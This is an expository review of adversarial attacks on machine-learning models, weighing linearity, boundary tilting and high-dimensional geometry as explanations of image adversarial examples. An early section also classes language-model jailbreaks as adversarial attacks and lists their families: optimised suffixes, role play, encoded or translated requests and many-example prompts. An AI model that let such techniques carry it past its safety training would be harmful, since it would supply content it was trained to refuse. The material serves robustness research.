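# Can one mechanism explain many kinds of adversarial attack?

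## What would it take for one mechanism to explain many kinds of attack?

An adversarial attack is an input built to make a machine-learning model fail. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) moved the pixel values in a photograph of a panda up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, a change too small to see. The network then labelled the panda a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Buckner recounts the example in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosopher's review of the subject.

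Another attack needs no computation. A user asks a chatbot to play a character who ignores the chatbot's usual rules, then asks that character for something the chatbot was trained to refuse. Anyone reading the message can see its purpose, yet chatbots have complied. An input that makes a safety-trained language model answer a request it was supposed to refuse is called a jailbreak. The altered panda is an adversarial example, an input that an attacker has changed so that a model gets it wrong even though its true label is the same.

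In both attacks, the attacker leaves alone what should determine the answer (the animal in the picture, the harm in the request) and changes something that should make no difference. A unifying account is the stronger claim that one mechanism inside models, or one property of their data, explains attacks from several families. If one such account is right, a defence aimed at the mechanism might stop attacks not yet invented. Otherwise, each family probably needs its own defence.

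Some researchers already class jailbreaks with other adversarial attacks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) treats the universal jailbreak, a piece of text that works when attached to almost any harmful question, as a particularly potent class of adversarial attack. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that attackers find some jailbreaks by the same sort of numerical search that produces image attacks. This is limited evidence of a shared mechanism, because a search finds whatever weakness a model has and could succeed against an image classifier and a chatbot for different reasons.

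### Classifiers, losses and activations

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a label. For a neural network, the input x is a list of numbers (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel in each colour), and the network's parameters θ, also numbers, determine how it turns that list into a probability for each label. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x when the right label is y. It is near zero when the network gives y a probability close to one, and it grows as that probability falls.

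The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises as each number increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to θ to lower the loss. An attacker who has a copy of the network can leave θ alone and use the gradient with respect to x to raise the loss, since it shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel will make the error worse. A language model produces text piece by piece and is not a classifier in this narrow sense, but researchers can treat its choice between refusing and answering as a two-way label.

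Between input and output, a network computes a list of numbers at each layer, called the layer's activation for that input. A direction is a line in activation space along which the network represents a property, such as "this request is harmful". An activation's position along a direction is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so an activation of (2, 1) lies at 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave early evidence that single units are no more meaningful than random directions. They found that the images that pushed a network furthest along a random direction were as alike in theme as the images that most activated a single unit.

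A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, and the simplest kind learns one direction. Jailbreak research often uses probes for refusal and harmfulness. A successful probe shows that the information is present at the layer it reads, but not that later layers use it.

### Measuring a change to the input

The perturbation set is the collection of changes an attacker may make. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) call this set S in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* and include it in their definition of security, so a network is robust only relative to a stated S. For images, S usually contains every change up to a certain size, and researchers measure size in several ways.

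Take a picture with three pixels, and a change that adds 3 to the first, leaves the second as it is and subtracts 4 from the third. The L∞ norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign, which here is 4. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5. The L1 norm is the total of all the changes, 7. Other changes to the same picture come out in a different order:

| Change to the three pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
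|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, −4) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 6.9 | 12 |
| (0, 0, 6) | 6 | 6 | 6 |

An L∞ limit of 4 allows the first two rows but not the last, and an L1 limit of 6 does the reverse. An L∞ limit therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole picture, while an L1 limit lets the attacker put the entire change into one pixel.

None of these norms matches human sight. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out that a small rotation barely changes how a picture looks but can move it a long way under any of these norms. The problem is worse for text, because words do not come in small increments. In NIST's example, a chatbot that refuses a prompt containing a forbidden word may accept the same prompt when the word is drawn as a pattern of characters, although both prompts mean the same thing.

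Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search a norm-bounded set for the most damaging change. With an L∞ limit, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here sgn keeps only the sign of each slope, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which moves any value outside the permitted set to the nearest permitted value. Suppose the three-pixel picture is (100, 150, 200), the L∞ limit is 4 and the step size is 3. If the slopes are positive, negative and positive, the first step gives (103, 147, 203). If all three slopes are positive there, the second step gives (106, 150, 206), which the projection changes to (104, 150, 204). The attacker repeats the step until the loss stops rising. A single step of this kind, called the fast gradient sign method, produced the panda picture.

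PGD can get stuck at a point that is only better than its neighbours, so Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters. For each of several test images, they started the search from 100,000 random points within the limit. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. From this, the researchers conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any other gradient-based attack restricted to the same S.

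Adversarial training uses such attacks as teaching material: the developer attacks the training inputs and trains the network to classify the attacked versions correctly. In the formulation of Mądry and colleagues it is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the worst permitted change δ for each input, and the outer part adjusts θ to lower the loss on it. Choosing the worst change is essential. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on single-step attacks and cut its error on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they trained on random noise of the same size, the error stayed above 86%. With PGD as the inner search, Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under attack on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.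 Even a perfect solution would cover only the changes in S, which in their experiments included no rotations or stickers.

### The main attack families

An attack family is a group of attacks that share a perturbation set or a way of changing the input. Image attacks fall mainly into four:

- Norm-bounded attacks, like the one on the panda, make a small change tailored to one picture.
- A universal perturbation is one small change that works on most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found a single pattern for each of six networks that altered the label of 78% to 94% of pictures they had not used in finding it.
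- A patch replaces a small area completely and leaves the rest untouched. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, laid a printed sticker on a table beside a banana, and a classifier that had reported "banana" with 97% confidence reported "toaster" with 99%.
- Rotations and shifts move the picture about. Engstrom and colleagues allowed turns of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the image size, and the worst combination for each picture took a classifier of ImageNet photographs from 76% accuracy to 31%.

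The corresponding list for language models is less tidy, since nobody has a norm that covers it:

- An optimised suffix is a string, often meaningless to a reader, that a search program finds and the attacker appends to a request.
- Role play gives the model a persona whose behaviour conflicts with its safety training.
- Encoded or translated requests put the same content into a cipher or a less common language, which the model can read but which its safety training may not have covered.
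- Many-example prompts place a long run of invented exchanges, in which an assistant complies, before the real request.

We group attacks by what they do to the input, regardless of who or what found them. NIST has a separate category for jailbreaks that another language model writes automatically. But those prompts may use role play or translation, and for the purpose of explanation they belong with other attacks that do the same.

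### Four levels of explanation

An account of these attacks may concern the training data, such as a faint pattern that predicts the label in ordinary photographs and that a tiny change can reverse. It may concern the geometry of input space, meaning where the boundaries between labels run and how close ordinary inputs are to them. It may concern internal representations, meaning the properties a network represents in its activations and the directions it uses to represent them. Or it may concern circuits, meaning the components that compute the behaviour and how each affects the next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, explains that representations and circuits need separate treatment because a description of an activation leaves out how later layers transform and combine its contents, and many behaviours arise only from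 that interaction.

Explanations at different levels can all be true. Suppose a faint texture predicts "dog" in the training photographs. In a network that has learned the texture, the boundary around "dog" will be close to many dog pictures in the direction that removes the texture. Some direction in a middle layer will track the texture, and particular components will carry the signal from there to the output. These four descriptions are of the same situation, so evidence for one isn't evidence against the others.

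Two explanations of an attack are rivals only if they make incompatible claims about the same thing. For example, one may trace the attack to a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data, while the other traces it to a blind spot of one trained model, with no predictive pattern behind it. But Buckner adds that a pattern can be useful for prediction and still be an artefact of the instrument, as lens flare is in photography.

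### Five tests for a unifying account

Explanations of adversarial attacks have a poor record. Buckner recounts that researchers first expected an attack to work only against the model it was made for, but attacks carried over to other models, even producing the same wrong labels. Researchers also expected simple image cleaning to solve the problem, but it solved only part of it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still calls the existing explanations "attempts". In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on the philosophy of science for standards for judging explanations of neural networks. The first four tests below adapt those standards.

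Does the account cover the known phenomena? One of them is the gap between chosen and random changes. Szegedy and colleagues buried handwritten digits in random noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, and a network still classified about half correctly. A chosen distortion about one sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Universal perturbations and the transfer of attacks between models also need explaining. An account could deal with each of these separately, however, and unify nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have a measure for the difference, which they name co-explanation:

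$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E) = \log \frac{P(x_1, \dots, x_n \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}$$

E is the explanation and the x's are observations. Suppose an explanation gives a model an even chance of being vulnerable to patches and an even chance of being vulnerable to rotations. If the weaknesses are independent, the chance of finding both is a quarter, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. If one mechanism always produces both or neither, the chance of finding both is a half and the ratio is 2. A unifying explanation should therefore predict that models with one weakness tend to have the other.

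One test of a proposed mechanism is whether it predicts a family of attacks that played no part in building the account. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare an explanation's fit to existing observations with a score on training data, and its success on new ones with a score on a test set. The choice of test set matters. If researchers derive a direction from role-play prompts and it accounts for new role-play prompts, they have learned something about role play. They would have some evidence of a shared mechanism if it also accounted for optimised suffixes.

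Changing the proposed cause should also change vulnerability. An account can pass the tests of coverage and held-out prediction through correlation alone, so testing the cause requires an intervention. Depending on the level of the account, this could mean retraining on altered data, varying the number of pixels, editing activations or disabling components. A cause is sufficient for a failure if producing it alone brings the failure about, and necessary if preventing it prevents the failure. Activation patching, which copies part of an activation from one run of a network into another, can test both. If copying a piece from the attacked panda's run into the clean panda's run yields "gibbon", the altered piece is sufficient for the error. If copying the clean piece into the attacked run restores "panda", the alteration was necessary for the error. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use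 and interpret activation patching*, apply these terms to the correct behaviour instead, so in their usage the second experiment shows what is sufficient to restore the right answer.

A mechanism can be sufficient for a failure without being necessary, and vice versa. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with simple logic gates. If either A or B is enough to cause a failure, neither is necessary, so an experimenter who blocks only A will see no effect and may wrongly dismiss it. If the failure requires both, each is necessary, but producing A alone does nothing. Real networks contain the first kind of redundancy. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of a disabled component's contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats the evidence for a circuit as strong only when patching restores the behaviour, disabling the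 circuit destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect extends to held-out examples. A successful defence is much weaker evidence. Adversarial training, for example, lowers vulnerability but can alter every parameter in the network, so its success does not identify a particular cause.

To explain an attack, an account has to rule something out. "The attack works by altering the network's activations" is true of every successful attack on an input, so it explains none of them. Brown and colleagues' account of the adversarial patch does rule something out. A classifier has to give one label to a picture that may hold several objects, so they believe that it learns to find the most salient one, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. They therefore expect a system that labels objects separately to report a toaster where the patch is and to leave its other labels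 unchanged, which an experiment could refute. But the account is narrow, since it gives no obvious reason why an imperceptible change should make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon.

Several different explanations can fit the same behaviour perfectly. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated candidate explanations of a single network and found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour without error, and several algorithms that perfectly matched its internal computation. A perfect fit to one behaviour therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right, and an explanation also has to make predictions that differ from those of the alternatives.

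Researchers need to measure what share of each attack family's successes the proposed mechanism accounts for, because a high average may come entirely from suffix attacks even if the mechanism fails to explain role play. If a family succeeds in 80% of attempts, and in 60% once researchers have removed the proposed cause, then on the simplest reading the mechanism accounts for a quarter of the successes. Researchers also need to remove causes in combination, because removing them one at a time can give misleading shares. If either of two routes is enough for an attack, removing one doesn't change the success rate, so each route scores zero even though together they explain every success. If the attack needs both routes, removing either one stops it, so each scores 100%.

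## Does linearity explain adversarial examples?

When Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, they could only guess at the cause. They suggested that misclassified images lie in pockets so rare that a test set would almost never include one, yet so densely scattered that every ordinary image has one close by. Fractions are spread along the number line in a similar way. There is one arbitrarily close to any point, but a number drawn at random is almost certainly not a fraction. The guess did not explain how training could produce such pockets. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, the common suspicion was that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so their output can change sharply between neighbouring inputs.

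One result in the 2013 paper already did not fit this suspicion well. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the products to get a score for each label, and picks the label with the highest score, so it cannot form pockets. Yet in Szegedy and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as two networks with two hidden layers. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, the average distortion needed to make the classifier get every digit wrong was 0.062 for the linear classifier and 0.058 and 0.065 for the two networks.

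### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues therefore began with the linear case. Let w be the list of weights for one score, and write the score of an image x as w·x. If an attacker adds a change η, the score moves by w·η. Suppose the attacker may change each input by at most ε. Each product is then largest when the change has the full size ε and the same sign as the weight, which gives

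$$\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} w \cdot \eta = \epsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \epsilon m n$$

where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the effect on the score grows with n.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Take m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the size of the change to the panda. The aligned change moves the score by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. In logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two labels, a shift of that size is enough to raise the probability of a label from about 0.5% to 99.5%. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the products cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is εm√n, or about 0.03. The aligned change has almost 400 times the effect of an equally faint random one, which accounts for the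 gap between chosen and random changes.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close to it around any given input, because designers build them that way to make them easy to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. If a network is nearly linear around x, its loss there is close to its tangent:

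$$L(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$$

The attacker now faces the same problem as before, with the gradient in place of the weights. The best change is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the sizes of the slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs only one gradient, and for logistic regression it finds the worst permitted change exactly. For a deep network its success is also a test of the theory, since on a loss that curved sharply within the limit, the tangent would often point the wrong way.

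The attack worked well on handwritten digits with ε = 0.25. A change that size is visible, but nearly every pixel is either ink or blank, and people can still read the digits. The linear model was a softmax classifier, which turns ten linear scores into probabilities. The deep model was a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Error on attacked digits |
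|---|---|
| Softmax classifier | 99.9% |
| Maxout network | 89.4% |
| Maxout network trained with ±0.25 added at random to each pixel | 86.2% |
| Maxout network trained with uniform random noise of up to 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Maxout network after adversarial training | 17.9% |

The two noise controls are better evidence about the mechanism than the last row is. Almost any theory in which the attack finds a consistent weakness would predict that training on the attack helps. The linear account also predicts that training on noise of the same size will not help, because noise has an average dot product of zero with any fixed direction and so rarely contains the change that causes the errors.

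### Transfer and radial basis functions

Pockets also don't easily explain why an attack on one model should fool another, since both models would need the same pocket in the same place. On the linear view, the attacker needs only a large enough change whose dot product with the gradient is positive. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit steadily along the attack direction and found that the wrong labels held over a wide range of ε. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) mapped these regions in more directions in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. For each of 100 small photographs, they found the direction in which the boundary was closest, then the closest direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to fifty. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly, and in an ordinarily trained network even the fiftieth change was hard to see, which is strong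 evidence against isolated pockets.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear account to predict that one change should work on many pictures, because under that account the direction of a change matters more than its starting point. Two years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed the prediction by finding such changes, which they called universal perturbations.

It is harder to explain why different models give an attacked image the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on a task all resemble the linear classifier that the same data would produce. They attacked the maxout network, then ran the attacked images through two simpler models, the softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network, which compares an input with stored templates and becomes less confident as the input moves away from them. When the maxout network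 and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The maxout and RBF networks did so in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong.

The difference supports the proposal, but 54.3% is also far above the roughly 11% expected from random guessing among nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network has a linear component of its own. A simpler possibility is that some digits look alike, so that a damaged 4 is closer to a 9 than to a 0 for any reasonable classifier. The earlier measurements by Szegedy and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the proposal. Attacks on their two deep networks fooled a linear classifier 29% and 38% of the time, but attacks on that classifier, with distortions of about the same size, fooled the deep networks only 2% and 4% of the time. If the deep networks were close copies of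 the linear classifier, its attacks should have fooled them much more often.

The RBF network was also the main evidence that a less linear model resists attack. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean digits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the fast gradient sign method is the best attack on a linear function and may be a poor one on a curved function. A second experiment avoids this problem, because Goodfellow and colleagues fed the models random noise instead of attacked digits. The maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98% of the noise images, the softmax classifier for 60%, and the RBF network for none. The linearity account predicts this overconfidence, because linear scores keep growing as an input moves away from the training data.

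A network can become nonlinear enough to resist a single-step attack and still be vulnerable to a multi-step one. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained a network on small photographs attacked with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the network's accuracy under that attack jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, while its accuracy under projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, fell from 40.1% to zero. The network had become so nonlinear around its inputs that the gradient at the original picture no longer pointed towards changes that would cause errors, but an attacker could still find those changes by recomputing the gradient at each step. Near-linearity is therefore not necessary for vulnerability. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) treats a larger loss of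 accuracy under the fast gradient sign method as a sign of a more linear network, and this result shows the risk in that measure. A study that measures linearity this way cannot also test whether linearity causes the vulnerability.

### Linear classifiers without adversarial examples

The best-known criticism of the linear account concerns linear classifiers themselves. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the effect of the attack and the ordinary score w·x both grow with n. If they grow at the same rate, extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. Tanay and Griffin trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s, first on images of 28 by 28 pixels and then on the same images enlarged to 200 by 200. To fool the classifier on 99% of the digits, they needed a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes,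 although the larger images had 51 times as many pixels.

Dimension could still matter in cases this experiment doesn't test. Enlarging a digit copies the same pattern onto more pixels, so the ordinary score grows in proportion to n. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the picture, the products in w·x would partly cancel and the score would grow only as √n, making a larger image easier to attack. The shift of 10.5 in the worked example is large only if ordinary scores are much smaller, and the formula εmn doesn't include them.

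Tanay and Griffin also built a problem that a linear classifier solves without having any adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A trained linear classifier gives pixels in the left half weights near zero and every pixel in the right half the same weight, m. The scores of the two classes then differ by 5,000m, and a change of ε per pixel moves the score by 5,000mε. An attacker starting from black therefore needs ε = 0.5 to reach the boundary, whatever the number of pixels, and this change turns the right half mid-grey. Any further change produces an image that people would also put in the other class. The images are high-dimensional and the classifier is perfectly linear, so these two properties together are not sufficient for adversarial examples.

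The alternative that Tanay and Griffin propose is boundary tilting. Suppose the two classes lie at −1 and +1 along a coordinate b, and that a second coordinate z is almost exactly zero in every picture. The natural boundary is at b = 0. A classifier could tilt it by an angle θ and use the score

$$b\cos\theta + z\sin\theta$$

Because z is near zero, the sign of the score still depends on b, so the tilted classifier labels the data just as well. But the distance from a picture at b = 1 to the boundary has shrunk from 1 to cos θ. At a tilt of 81 degrees it is 0.16, and the shortest path to the boundary runs almost entirely along z, where real pictures hardly vary. This change is hard to detect from accuracy. In a calculation by Tanay and Griffin, the variance of the data along z is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, and tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the label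 of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin could also control the tilt through regularisation, a penalty during training that discourages a classifier from fitting every oddity in its data. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, the boundary stayed within 3 degrees of the one halfway between the class averages. Without it, the boundary tilted by 87 degrees to fit the noise images, and barely visible, speckled changes could then fool the classifier. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from about 4 degrees to 83. Szegedy and colleagues' measurements on linear classifiers fit this pattern. A very heavy penalty on the weights raised the distortion needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, though it also raised the ordinary error rate from 7% to 20%.

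Vulnerability changes in these experiments while every classifier stays exactly linear, so something other than linearity must cause the change. The experiments are weaker evidence about deep networks. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that deep networks suffer from a curved version of the same tilting, caused by overfitting. Overfitting alone gives no reason to expect attacks to transfer between networks trained on separate data. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. On the 3s and 7s, however, the classifier with the fewest errors on new digits had a moderate tilt, so tilt is not always a fault. Directions in which the data vary little may carry information about the label, as the account based on non-robust features supposes.

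### Counting linear regions

Researchers can test the assumption of linearity directly in a network built from ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. As long as none of them switches, the network computes a single linear function. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (2019) proves that the inputs sharing one pattern of on and off ReLUs form a region with flat sides. Together, these regions cover the whole input space.

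Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to list every linear region that a straight line passes through. Their method follows the line through the network layer by layer and records each point at which a unit switches on or off. In their toy example, a network with two ReLUs takes a person's age and income as inputs. The line runs from a 20-year-old earning $30,000 to a 30-year-old earning $50,000. At the start, only the second unit is on. The first switches on at about age 23 and the second switches off shortly before 27, so the line passes through three linear regions. On real networks with more than 60,000 units, the calculation often takes only seconds.

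They then drew lines from test images to versions altered with the fast gradient sign method. On the strictest reading of the linear account, an image and its attacked version should lie in the same region. Instead, the lines crossed many regions, with a median of 1.36 times as many as lines in random directions for handwritten digits and 1.78 times as many for small colour photographs. For about a quarter of the digits, however, the attack line crossed no more regions than the random one. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the account's fundamental assumption.

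They falsified the strict version, but Goodfellow and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on it. A count of crossings cannot measure curvature, because a function's slope can stay nearly the same across many regions or reverse at a single border. The effect of a crossing depends on which units are on and on their weights, as *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) notes in a related proof.

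Sotoudeh and Thakur recognized this difficulty and also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the line, finding an average difference of more than 250%. This is much better evidence against the tangent approximation, but it isn't conclusive. The attack depends on how fast the loss climbs along one line, and the gradient's components in other directions can change greatly without affecting that rate. For example, if the attack runs along the first coordinate and the gradient goes from (1, 0) to (1, 2.5), the gradient has changed by 250% but the loss still climbs at the same rate.

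Other measurements give a mixed picture. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reproduces plots of the labels around many small photographs, in which the boundary looks roughly straight. Each plot covers only two directions, the attack direction and a random one. Paiton and colleagues measured curvature in many more directions and found that the boundary curves more in those an attacker would use than in random ones, which agrees with the region counts. Comparing the loss after one attack step with the loss after many steps tests the tangent directly. In the network that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained, the loss after many steps was never more than 5% above the loss after one step until the sudden collapse. That network had already been trained against the attack, so the figure may not hold for ordinary networks.

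### Steep slopes and sensitive directions

Most of the evidence suggests that making networks robust makes them more linear, the opposite of what we would expect if they were vulnerable because they are too linear. Paiton and colleagues found flatter boundaries after adversarial training. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained for provable robustness with a method called DiffAI crossed about a third as many linear regions along the attack line as ordinary networks did. Networks trained against projected gradient descent crossed fewer on photographs, though slightly more on digits. Andriushchenko and Flammarion increased linearity directly by adding a penalty that keeps the gradient pointing the same way throughout the permitted set. This prevented the collapse and produced networks that withstood the stronger attack.

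The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues is consistent with these results, although their claim that models are too linear is not. In the formula, a small change raises the loss by ε times the total size of the slopes, so a linear loss is vulnerable only if it is steep. Near-linearity makes the steep directions easy to find, because one gradient at the starting image then describes the loss over the whole permitted set. This explains why an attack that computes only one gradient works so often. Near-linearity explains much less about rotations, which can change many pixels far beyond the range where a linear approximation is reliable.

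However, this explanation takes the weights as given. The worked example assumed the figure of 0.01, and the account doesn't explain why training should attach weight to a faint pattern of speckles that people ignore. The classifier of black and white half-images and its badly tilted counterpart are both linear and have the same number of inputs, yet the first is sensitive only to the feature that defines the classes and the second mainly to noise. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the missing cause in how networks pack many features into few dimensions.

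## Does high-dimensional geometry make adversarial examples unavoidable?

The linear account attributes adversarial examples to how people design and train networks. A more pessimistic account is that they come from the number of input dimensions. On this view, if a classifier of high-dimensional data misclassifies even a few inputs, almost every input is close to one of them, whatever the classifier's design.

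This view rests on concentration of measure, the fact that in a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any region that is not tiny. Take the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so when n is large, nearly all points are near the equator. On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface has its edge at height 0.98. In 500 dimensions, the edge is at height 0.10, almost at the equator, so nearly all points are close to the cap. A region of any other shape that covers 1% of the sphere is, on average, at least as close to the sphere's points.

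### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on artificial data. Each input was a point in 500 dimensions, on a sphere of radius 1 or a larger one of radius 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points to tell which sphere a point was on, and it made no errors on 20 million new points. They attacked it with projected gradient descent, keeping each altered point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the attack found no errors.

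Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier. If a classifier labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, then up to a constant factor the average distance to the nearest error is at most

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. At 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, the expression gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. To double that distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all came close to the limit.

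The theorem doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and such classifiers exist for this task. One of the three designs, whose boundary was an ellipsoid, learned the task perfectly and had no adversarial examples when it was given new points throughout training. When it trained on only a million points, the ellipsoid was wrong along most of its 500 axes, although random testing still found no errors. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs another robust classifier for the two spheres. Geometry therefore places rare errors close to ordinary points, but it doesn't make errors unavoidable.

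### Limits that apply even to perfect classifiers

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that doesn't require any ordinary errors. Take pictures with n values between 0 and 1, and a classifier that gives a class's label to at most half of all possible pictures. Let U be the highest density that the class reaches anywhere, with U = 1 if its pictures are spread evenly over all possibilities. The chance that the classifier mislabels a random picture of the class, or would do so after a change of L2 length ε or less, is at least

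$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

This corrected form comes from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). It gives 99.3% for U = 1 and ε = 1. In a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, a change of length 1, spread evenly, shifts each value by about 4.6 brightness levels out of 255.

However, a class with U = 1 consists of pure static. Neighbouring pixels in real pictures tend to be alike, so real pictures occupy a small part of the space and U is enormous. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) raises the related objection that natural pictures may lie in the middle of a high-dimensional region, even though most points in such a region lie near its edge.

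Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the data matter more than the dimension. They proved that enlarging digits by copying pixels does not change the limit if the permitted change grows in proportion, which agrees with Tanay and Griffin's experiment on enlarged digits. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training.

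Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed instead that a smooth generator produces each picture from d random numbers, so that a small change in the numbers makes only a small change in the picture. If the picture changes by at most L times as much as the numbers do, and no label covers more than half the data, then at least 83% of pictures are within 2L of a different label. A picture's typical length, in suitable units, is about √d, so this distance is relatively small when d is large. The result would apply to people too, so Fawzi and colleagues argue that if human vision does withstand small changes, natural images cannot come from a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

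### Errors in ordinary noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the geometric argument to real image classifiers. Suppose we add noise to a picture by drawing the change to each value from a bell curve of spread σ, and a classifier mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. Suppose also that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and it also follows a bell curve of spread σ. The boundary must be at the distance that this part exceeds in a share μ of cases:

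$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

This formula doesn't include the number of inputs, n, but the length of a typical noise vector depends on it and is about σ√n. With 3,072 inputs, σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away, while a typical noise vector has length 5.5. The classifier is therefore correct after 99% of random changes of that length, but a change chosen to cause an error can be less than a twentieth as long.

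Ford and colleagues compared the distances predicted by the formula with the distances to errors that projected gradient descent found for several networks, on small photographs and on ImageNet. The two were close for most pictures. The formula assumes a flat boundary when applied to clean pictures. But for the noisy copies, a theorem guarantees that the median distance to the nearest error is at most what the formula predicts, whatever the shape of the error region.

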